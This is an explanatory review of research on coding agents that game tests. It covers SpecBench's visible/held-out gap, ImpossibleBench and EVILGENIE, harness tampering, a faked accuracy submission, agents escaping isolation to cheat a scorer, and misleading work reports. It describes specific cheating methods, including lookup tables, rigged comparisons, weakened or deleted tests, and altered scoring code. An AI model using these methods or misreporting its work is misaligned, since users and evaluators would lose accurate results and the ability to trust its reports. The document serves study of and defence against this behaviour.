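The visible tests check one feature at a time. In the task of building an SQL database, for example, they check separately whether a query can select columns, join two tables and group rows. The held-out tests combine these features in one query, as a user would. Both suites stay within the written specification, which tells the agent that people will use the features together, and the reference program for each task passes both. The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

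Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out)

Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking gap" for Δ, an agent's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the held-out ones. An agent that passes every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

Across about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, nearly all the visible scores were close to the maximum, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores under three methods of organising its attempts.

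The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. Weak and strong models had almost the same visible scores, so a user who looked only at those scores could not have told the models apart.

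Longer search didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it, especially in the worst runs. An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in the *SpecBench* paper, shows this more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. The visible measure was the speed of each piece on its own, but the real goal was to train a complete model faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

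The most extreme case was large-scale special-casing in a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests, which was the lookup table.

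### Is every gap reward hacking?

Ordinary bugs can cause a gap between the pass rates on the two suites. Zhao and colleagues argue that any gap shows the agent gaming the visible tests, because a correct program would pass both suites. A correct program would pass both, but an incorrect one may fail without any gaming. Suppose each feature works in 95% of the situations where a test uses it, independently of the others. Tests of one feature then pass 95% of the time, and tests that combine three features pass 0.95³, or 86%, of the time, which is a gap of nine points. A diligent programmer who then fixes every visible failure may widen the gap further.

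The benchmark's own cases support this reading. One SQL database passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones because the agent had written each feature separately, and the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate reward hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they classified. (The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth nine points.)

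Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project, with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. It accepted them because its developers' test suite contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking. But the compiler wasn't written to pass SpecBench's visible tests, so fitting the code to those tests can't have caused the gap.

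Agents that had never seen the visible tests would make a better comparison, because if they had the same gap, seeing the tests would not explain it. Zhao and colleagues varied how many tests the agents saw but always showed them some. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once something drew its attention to it. But the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

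Some people use "reward hacking" for any program that does well on visible tests and badly on held-out ones, whatever the reason. By that definition the whole gap is reward hacking, but the term then means little more than "false pass". The gap is a useful measure of how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs, regardless of why the agent wrote the bugs.

### The library that nobody used

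In June 2026, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz described in *Building to the Test* an agent that passes genuine tests but leaves out what the user asked for. They gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working data table for web pages, written with the React framework, and asked it to recreate the table for another framework, Angular, as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. They told it explicitly that a single demonstration page would not be enough.

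A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a browser. A browser can't open a library directly, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the tests could run them at any time, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each had three runs in each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition the agent had no tests. In another it had the tests and an instruction to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped that warning and some of the other guidance.

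Ma and colleagues then examined the code for four of the table's functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. They checked whether the demo used the library for each function or contained its own copy.

| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs where the demo did not use the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
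| Tests with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

The agent in the run with 161 passes had access to the tests but never ran them. The other eleven runs with access had nearly perfect scores, but in seven of them at least one function worked only because of code in the demo. The library either contained an unused version of the function or had none. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. According to its work report, 222 tests had passed, but the researchers' score for that run was 221.

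To confirm that the unused code was unused, the researchers disabled all twelve unused library functions and reran the tests. The scores never changed, so a programmer who installed one of these libraries would have been relying on code that no test had run. In one GPT run, for example, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change left only 17 of the 29 passing.

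Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating. The agent couldn't read the tests' code, a correct library would have passed all 222, and no instruction made passing them the goal. They reserve "reward hacking" for cases where an agent exploits a flawed measure, and they consider this measure sound. But the tests could not detect whether the demo used the library. By the broader definition, the result is reward hacking even if the agent meant no harm.

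The evidence about what the agents were doing is mixed. In one GPT run, the agent announced a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", the harness being the program that ran the tests. But the final reports describe the library as complete. The researchers think the agents' messages point more to a failure of integrity than to a lack of competence, but they don't rule out a lack of competence.

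Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this is, and the researchers leave that question open. They defend the small sample by arguing that a carefully controlled case is enough to show that something can happen. The zero in the table's first row is also partly a result of the setup. None of the six agents without tests made a demo, so they had no place to put a duplicate of the library's code, and the researchers had to write demos for them.

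Access to the tests also helped in some ways. The agents without them delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. One of these agents considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough, and it failed 33 of the 222 tests. Four of Claude's six runs with the tests passed everything and used the library throughout. But none of those four included unit tests or a file for publishing the library, though Claude had included both in all three runs without the tests.

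### One misunderstanding, written twice

An agent that writes both the code and the tests uses the same understanding of the task for both. If it has the leap-year rule wrong, any test it writes for February 2100 will contain the same mistake as the function.

The expected value may also come from the code itself. An agent can run `days_in_month(2100, 2)`, see 29 and copy that number into a test. The test will pass until somebody changes the function, so it can catch accidental changes later (regression testing), but its first pass is no evidence that 29 is right. If an agent wrote all its tests this way, wrong code would always pass, and the user's confidence would stay at 60%.

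Most suites would fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the agent's wrong code comes from misunderstanding the task, and the tests are always based on the same misunderstanding, so this half always passes. The other half comes from slips and still passes 30% of the time. Wrong code then passes 65% of the time overall, and a pass gives 70% confidence that the code is correct instead of 83%.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports how well tests detect errors when models write them after faulty code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python exercises. The researchers kept at most one wrong solution per task, choosing the one whose error was hardest to detect, and had models write tests for it. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the errors, compared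 with 25% for tests written independently of it. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers excluded crashes and easy errors. If all of an agent's wrong code were this hard to catch, 86% of it would pass the tests written afterwards, and a pass would raise the user's confidence from 60% to only 64%, or to 67% with the independent tests. Writing the tests first helps, but not much if the model has misunderstood the task from the start.

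*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test suites written by models miss many more errors in human code than in model-written code, which suggests that models anticipate some kinds of error better than others. This is mildly reassuring for a user whose code and tests both come from a model. But a model that can anticipate typical mistakes may still miss one it has just made in its own code.

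Asking other models for a second opinion doesn't guarantee an independent check either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges, so a majority vote would have accepted them too.

### What agents put in their tests

A test can detect a wrong answer only if it compares the answer with something. These three lines all run the faulty function on February 2100:

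```python
days_in_month(2100, 2)
assert days_in_month(2100, 2) is not None
assert days_in_month(2100, 2) == 28
```

The top line fails only if the function crashes, and the middle one fails only if it crashes or returns nothing. The bottom line catches the error.

In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (June 2026), Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim examined the assertions in 86,156 sets of changes to test files, which five coding agents made in 33,596 GitHub pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025. They called a set strong if it added at least one assertion that checked a specific value, an error, a data type or the contents of a result. They called it weak if it added no assertions or only looser ones, such as a check that a result exists or that one function called another. By this standard, 80.2% of the sets were weak.

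That figure makes the tests look worse than they were. The program that sorted the changes looked only at added lines, so a small edit to a file full of good assertions could count as weak. New files are a fairer sample because every line in them is an addition. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex accounted for 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly affected the overall figure. All five agents have changed since mid-2025.

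Even a strong check may be wrong. The test that wrongly expects 29 days in February 2100 would count as strong, because the sorting program can detect that a line compares two values but not whether the expected value is correct. Mutation testing, which plants errors in the code to see whether the tests fail, can reveal tests that check too little.

Project maintainers seem to value strong checks, or something associated with them. Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with several kinds of strong check had 28% higher odds of being merged than those with only weak checks, after adjusting for size, agent, type of task and other differences. Before adjustment, the pull requests with strong checks were merged less often, at 59.7% against 72.6%, but they were also much larger.

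### Do agent-written tests find bugs?

Agents often use test files to see what the code does rather than to check it automatically. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for an issue and went on to solve it, its test files contained an average of 20 print statements and five assertions per issue. The other models in the study also wrote more print statements than assertions. Printing a value can help an agent find a bug, but a program that only prints will finish without an error even if the value is wrong.

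Models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and created new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%. Within one model, the presence of tests gave a user almost no indication of whether an issue was solved. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of all the issues and 75.6% of those for which it wrote tests.

Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every issue and again solved 359 of the 500, gaining 27 issues and losing 27 others. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write tests, the two models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues and used far less computing. None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. The results are also compatible with a loss of about six percentage points for each of the latter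 two models, so they don't prove that the tests were useless. The agents could also still run the projects' existing tests.

Tools built to generate tests have a mixed record. *REAgent* (2026) counted a generated test as correct if it reproduced the reported bug in the old code and passed after the human developers' fix, with no failures in the tests of existing behaviour. When a model wrote tests from the issue alone, 13% were correct. *REAgent*'s method, which works from a more detailed statement of the requirements and improves the tests over several rounds, raised this to between 23% and 46%. Although many of the tests were still wrong, they helped the system produce more correct patches.

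The tests in Ahmed and colleagues' study were also better evidence than the figures for revised patches suggest. A tool wrote them from the issue and the old code, without access to the patch. About 51% of Claude's first patches solved their issues, compared with 78% of those that passed the generated test immediately.

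## How have agents special-cased, weakened or rewritten tests?

Most of the false passes described so far came from missing tests, misunderstandings and ordinary bugs. Researchers and users have also recorded many cases in which an agent got tests to pass by special-casing, weakening or rewriting them instead of doing the task.

The problem is older than language models. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes GenProg, a program from around 2012 that repaired code by a process modelled on evolution. When the task was to sort a list, GenProg produced code that returned an empty list. This passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list always is. GenProg kept this code because it scored well, without any notion of cheating.

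### Four routes to a green result

Codex special-cased on a large scale when it used a lookup table in place of a C compiler, but special-casing can take only a few lines of code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives examples from a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task. In one, GPT-4.1 was repairing Sphinx, a documentation generator. It added code that checked for a name that only the test used and returned the text the test expected.

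Other cases are harder to classify. Claude Code solved one contest problem properly for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones, with a comment that most of the large tests probably had that answer. Gabor and colleagues call this a heuristic solution, which they consider undesirable but don't count as reward hacking.

Agents also edit or delete tests. One developer complained on Reddit that Claude had "just casually deleted my test file". In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, a faulty test from scikit-learn had a line requiring two things to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the line to require the same object, although its instructions said in capital letters not to modify the tests.

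A weakened test stays in place but checks less. If an agent changes `== 28` to `is not None`, the number of passing tests stays the same, so no test appears to be missing. GPT-5 got a similar effect without opening the test file. A Django test required one value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 replaced the value with an object that compared equal to any string, so both assertions passed. A user who read only the changes to the test files would have seen nothing wrong.

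Agents have also interfered with the program that runs or scores the tests. Zhong and colleagues mention an evaluation by METR in which OpenAI's o3 altered the timing function to trick the scoring program. In Gabor and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini CLI edited the test program after a failed run and removed its time limit. The edit was unnecessary, because the agent's solution was correct and passed the original program too.

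### How common is each kind?

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, as it worked on tasks made from real GitHub pull requests. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of its attempts. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and how often attempts that included it passed. One attempt can include several behaviours.

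| Category in *The Verification Horizon* | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Fits the code to the tests it can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's saved history for clues | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Shapes the patch around the evaluation | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Alters the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
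| External fix lookup | Looks up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Finds the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Alters what the tests accept | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Special-casing belongs under visible-test overfitting, and edited or weakened tests belong under test-oracle tampering. Three of the categories involve finding the answer without changing the tests. This makes benchmark results unreliable, but programmers at work can usually look up how someone else fixed the same bug, and a user who only wants the bug fixed may welcome this. The Qwen Team therefore calls all seven behaviours "hacking-susceptible" and does not treat each instance as proof of cheating.

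Attempts that included tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to its precautions, which included removing later versions of the code from each project's history. But agents probably tamper mainly when they are failing, which would lower the pass rate of these attempts even if tampering helped. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

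A special case is often hard to distinguish from a clumsy but sincere solution. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making existing tasks impossible. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. In the one-off version, a single expected value is wrong, such as 31 days for April 2024. In the conflicting version, the suite keeps the correct test and adds a wrong one, so April must have both 30 and 31 days.

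The researchers instructed the agent to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that obeyed would never pass, so they count every pass as cheating. They made both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed.

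GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 cheated on about half of the conflicting versions, while GPT-4.1 produced only 13 cheating runs on them across two setups. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off versions.

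The one-off figure of 76% for SWE-bench may be too high, because many of the benchmark's tests check details that the issue never mentions. If Claude altered one of those details, the new test did not contradict the issue, and an agent that complied with it broke no instruction. The researchers discarded any altered test that the original developers' fix could pass, but this only shows that the remaining tests conflict with that fix. The 54% for the conflicting version is more reliable, because its tests require one value to be two things, which no reading of the issue allows.

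The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their runs: editing tests, special-casing, rigging comparisons as in the Django example, and counting calls so that the same input gave different answers at different times. Making the tests read-only therefore reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests altogether cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

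Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated on the contest problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions when told to implement the function "and pass all tests", but on only 1% under the strict instructions described above. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Even the loosest instructions forbade editing the tests. The wording mattered much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where the strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

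Letting agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks, while raising the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

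### Cheating on tasks that have an honest solution

A high rate on impossible tasks doesn't show how often agents cheat on ordinary ones. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all of which they could solve legitimately. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a test file and the program that ran the tests, and it could edit all three. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

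In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. In one problem, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a valid answer. For one input, the first number can be any positive whole number, but the test accepts only 20250126. An agent can pass by reading the test and writing that number into the code, but it has almost no chance of guessing the number without seeing the test.

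| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound problems (145): wrote in test answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sound problems: changed the tests or test program before the final run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound problems: heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Problems with faulty tests (9): wrote in test answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Clear reward hacking was rare on the sound problems, at no more than about 2% for any of the three agents. It was common on the problems with faulty tests, though there were only nine of these. An agent that copied 20250126 into its code may still have solved the problem correctly for every other input, and Gabor and colleagues accept that this could reasonably count as benign.

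The study compared three ways to detect cheating: held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language models that read the finished solution. Held-out tests were disappointing. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test and failed a held-out one, but only seven of these were reward hacking; three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests as well. Claude Code also hard-coded the answers to a few tests in some solutions that still failed other visible tests, so checking only solutions that passed the visible tests would have missed them.

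The model judges did better on the sound problems, where GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm. The check for edited files showed that Gemini CLI had deleted the test files in five runs after its solution passed, which neither of the other methods could detect. In one of those runs it planned the deletion from the start, apparently to tidy up. The deletions did not improve its score, but they removed the files needed to repeat the tests.

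Judges are less reliable on larger projects. In Zhong and colleagues' study, judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied longer jobs, such as cleaning data, training a small model on it and reporting the model's performance. A program outside the agent's reach recalculated the right answers, and a separate set of rules searched the logs for six kinds of exploit. These include tampering and special-casing, but the most common were skipping or faking required steps (31%) and reading answers from files that were not part of the task (24%).

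In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and inferred that the program never opened the file containing the trained model. The agent then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. The submission passed every automatic check. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as a sensible priority given the time available.

Rates among the 13 models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the honest route longer without changing the shortcuts. Every model's rate rose, with the two Claude models reaching 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither Claude increase is statistically significant alone, but the pattern across all 13 models is.

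Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment that restricted which files agents could read and protected the files used for scoring. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents' success rate stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

### What developers and evaluators have disclosed

AI companies report some of this behaviour in their models' system cards. Gabor and colleagues summarise Anthropic's results on coding tasks chosen because they invite reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5% of the time, and Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged 14% of the model's runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, both figures were 1%. Anthropic has not released the tasks or shown how accurate the classifier is, so outsiders can't check the improvement. OpenAI has described reward hacking by an early version of one of its "o"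 series models.

In METR's 2025 figures, o3's rate of reward hacking varied widely between task sets. It was 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but 0.7% on HCAST, another task set. GPT-5 reward hacked in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) across both sets.

In November 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, published an overview of cheating in agent evaluations. It quotes METR's observation that models had tried, often successfully, to raise their scores "by modifying the tests or scoring code" or by finding the answers used to check them. It also says that agents working on SWE-bench Verified had found later versions of a project's code in its saved history. Scale AI caught models searching the internet for benchmark answers. When it blocked the site that hosted many of them, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

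The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its involvement that month. Also in July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

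There is much less information about everyday use. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts. A language model labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering and 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't include how many tasks went well. It probably also undercounts tampering, because users are less likely to notice a weakened test that passes than missing files.

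### Rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. For reward hacking, the tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates taken directly from the tracker with tracker rates reported by Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
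| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates cover much more than tests. Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent crosses a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how often a model weakens assertions. Small differences between models also mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

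*BAITBENCH* (August 2026) reports a much higher figure. It gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking by the benchmark's standards. *BAITBENCH* describes this as a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available. But most real tasks don't have planted shortcuts, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

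### Why agents game tests

Many developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that pass the tests. This makes the actions in those attempts more likely. Because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, an agent that passes by editing a test becomes more likely to edit tests again.

The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo on test results alone, then trained it with an additional monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour. Without the monitor, the model passed the tests on about 78% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but more than half of those passes involved behaviour that the monitor would have flagged. With the monitor, it passed on only 66%, but nearly all of those passes were free of such behaviour. Comparing only the pass rates would therefore have favoured the worse model. The comparison somewhat favours the monitored version, because training and evaluation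 used the same kind of monitor, so any shortcut that the monitor missed would go unflagged in both.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models also suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and the first stage of training. V3 then learned mainly from examples and had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero learned mainly from reinforcement learning and had a rate of 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

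Models can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning, because their training examples often come from other models, some of which may have cheated. *Countdown-Code* describes an experiment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic problem or manipulate the program that checks its answer. Models learned to cheat when only 1% of their training examples showed cheating, and reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior and spread it to other kinds of task.

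Faulty or impossible tasks are another cause. In Gabor and colleagues' study, Codex hard-coded test answers on four of the nine problems with faulty tests and one of the 145 with sound tests. The role of difficulty is less clear. Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more on the impossible versions of easier ones. Both results make sense if an agent cheats when the honest route looks much longer than the shortcut. In Thaman's harder tasks, the honest route took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, while the shortcut stayed the same length. An impossible task has no honest route, and an agent finds that out sooner when the rest of the task is easy.

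Agents may also not know which of two conflicting instructions has priority. If a user asks an agent to "implement this description and pass all the tests" and one of the tests is wrong, the user might want it to follow either the description or the test. The fall in GPT-5's cheating rate on contest problems, from 92% to 1%, suggests that much of its cheating there came from this kind of ambiguity.

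Clearer instructions have reduced cheating in other studies but haven't eliminated it. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid methods reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where cheating mostly meant looking up the answer. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with stricter instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation system.

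### When changing a test is the right thing to do

Programmers often change tests because a test contains a mistake or because the user has asked for new behaviour that makes the old expectation wrong. Gabor and colleagues argue that much of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* consisted of correcting a wrong test, which would arguably be desirable if the instructions had not forbidden it. The scikit-learn edit is an example, since the test was wrong.

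The edit itself may not show whether an agent corrected a test or tampered with it. Suppose a project's tests mistakenly expect 29 days in February 2100. An agent that adds the century rule to `days_in_month` has to change that 29 to 28, or its correct function will fail. In the earlier example of tampering, the agent also changed a 29 to 28, but it did so in the test for February 2024 so that its wrong function would pass.

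To tell a correction from tampering, it helps to know whether the agent had permission to change the test and whether it disclosed the change. Permission can be implicit, as when a user asks for the century rule and an existing test contradicts it. If the user says "do not modify the tests", the agent no longer has that permission, even for tests that are wrong, and should report the problem and leave the test failing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 explained its scikit-learn edit in a comment but had no permission to make the edit. Gemini CLI mentioned the deleted test files in its messages, but nobody had asked it to delete them.

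NIST instead defines cheating by what the evaluation's designer intended, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule or knew one existed. This definition suits evaluators, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. A user deciding whether to trust an agent's explanation has more reason to care whether the agent had permission to change a test and disclosed the change. An agent that did both can still be wrong about the test, but the user knows where to look for the mistake.

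An agent's explanation has to disclose any conflict between the tests and the task. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Django's developers wanted its MySQL code to stop relying on two outdated option names, but an altered test required the old name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 made the code do what the test required and justified this as "backward compatibility". This explanation convinced another instance of Claude Opus that the work was legitimate, although the code did the opposite of what the task asked.

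In its work report on the calendar function, an agent could write, "I changed the expected value for February 2100 from 29 to 28, because century years are leap years only if 400 divides them." The user can check that claim in a minute. "All tests pass" would be equally true but would give the user no reason to look at the test.

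## How often do agents misreport what they tested?

Disclosing a changed test helps the user only if the rest of the work report is accurate. An agent can leave the tests alone and still give a false account of them. With the three tests for `days_in_month`, it could do so in four ways:

| What happened | What the agent reports |
|---|---|
| The agent never ran the tests | "All three tests pass." |
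| One of the three tests failed | "All three tests pass." |
| The tests passed, and then the agent rewrote the function | "The finished function passes all three tests." |
| The finished function passed all three tests | "The function is correct for every month of every year." |

A pass credited to the wrong version is harder to spot in the terminal log than an invented run or a hidden failure, because the log does contain a pass. Readers can tell only from the order of events that it came before the version it is credited to.

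### Claims that agents took back

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied misreporting in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions that developers chose to record and publish. They looked for exchanges in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the trajectory and sorted 339 into four categories. They left out another 56 because the records didn't show what state the work had been in.

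| Category | What the agent gets wrong | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | Says that work is complete or functioning when the records don't establish it | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | Misstates a number, an action or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | Presents a guess about a cause as fact, or states a false rule about a tool | 42 | 12.4% |
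| Misattributed evidence | Credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, component or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

The study's narrower subtypes roughly match the four ways of misreporting a test. In 13 claims, the agent misstated what it had done, a subtype that would include invented test runs. Another 21 claims misstated the result of a check, 13 credited work or results to the wrong component, and 12 credited them to the wrong version. In 56 claims, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked.

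These shares describe the false claims that users caught. A user soon notices a feature that doesn't work, but may never find out that a test didn't run if the code is fine. Invented test runs could therefore be more common among all false claims than among these 339.

One of the misreported results involved a linter, a program that searches code for likely errors and untidy formatting. The agent filtered the linter's output to keep only lines with the word "Checked". This left a summary showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The linter prints that summary even when it has found problems, and the agent's filter had removed the lines describing them.

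In another session, the agent deployed a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it showed an older version because the old program was still running and the new one had not started.

An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to extend. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

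Even tests of the right feature can miss a case. One agent had to give every table in a database the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the table was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's key already had the new format, the code stopped before the step that added the indexes.

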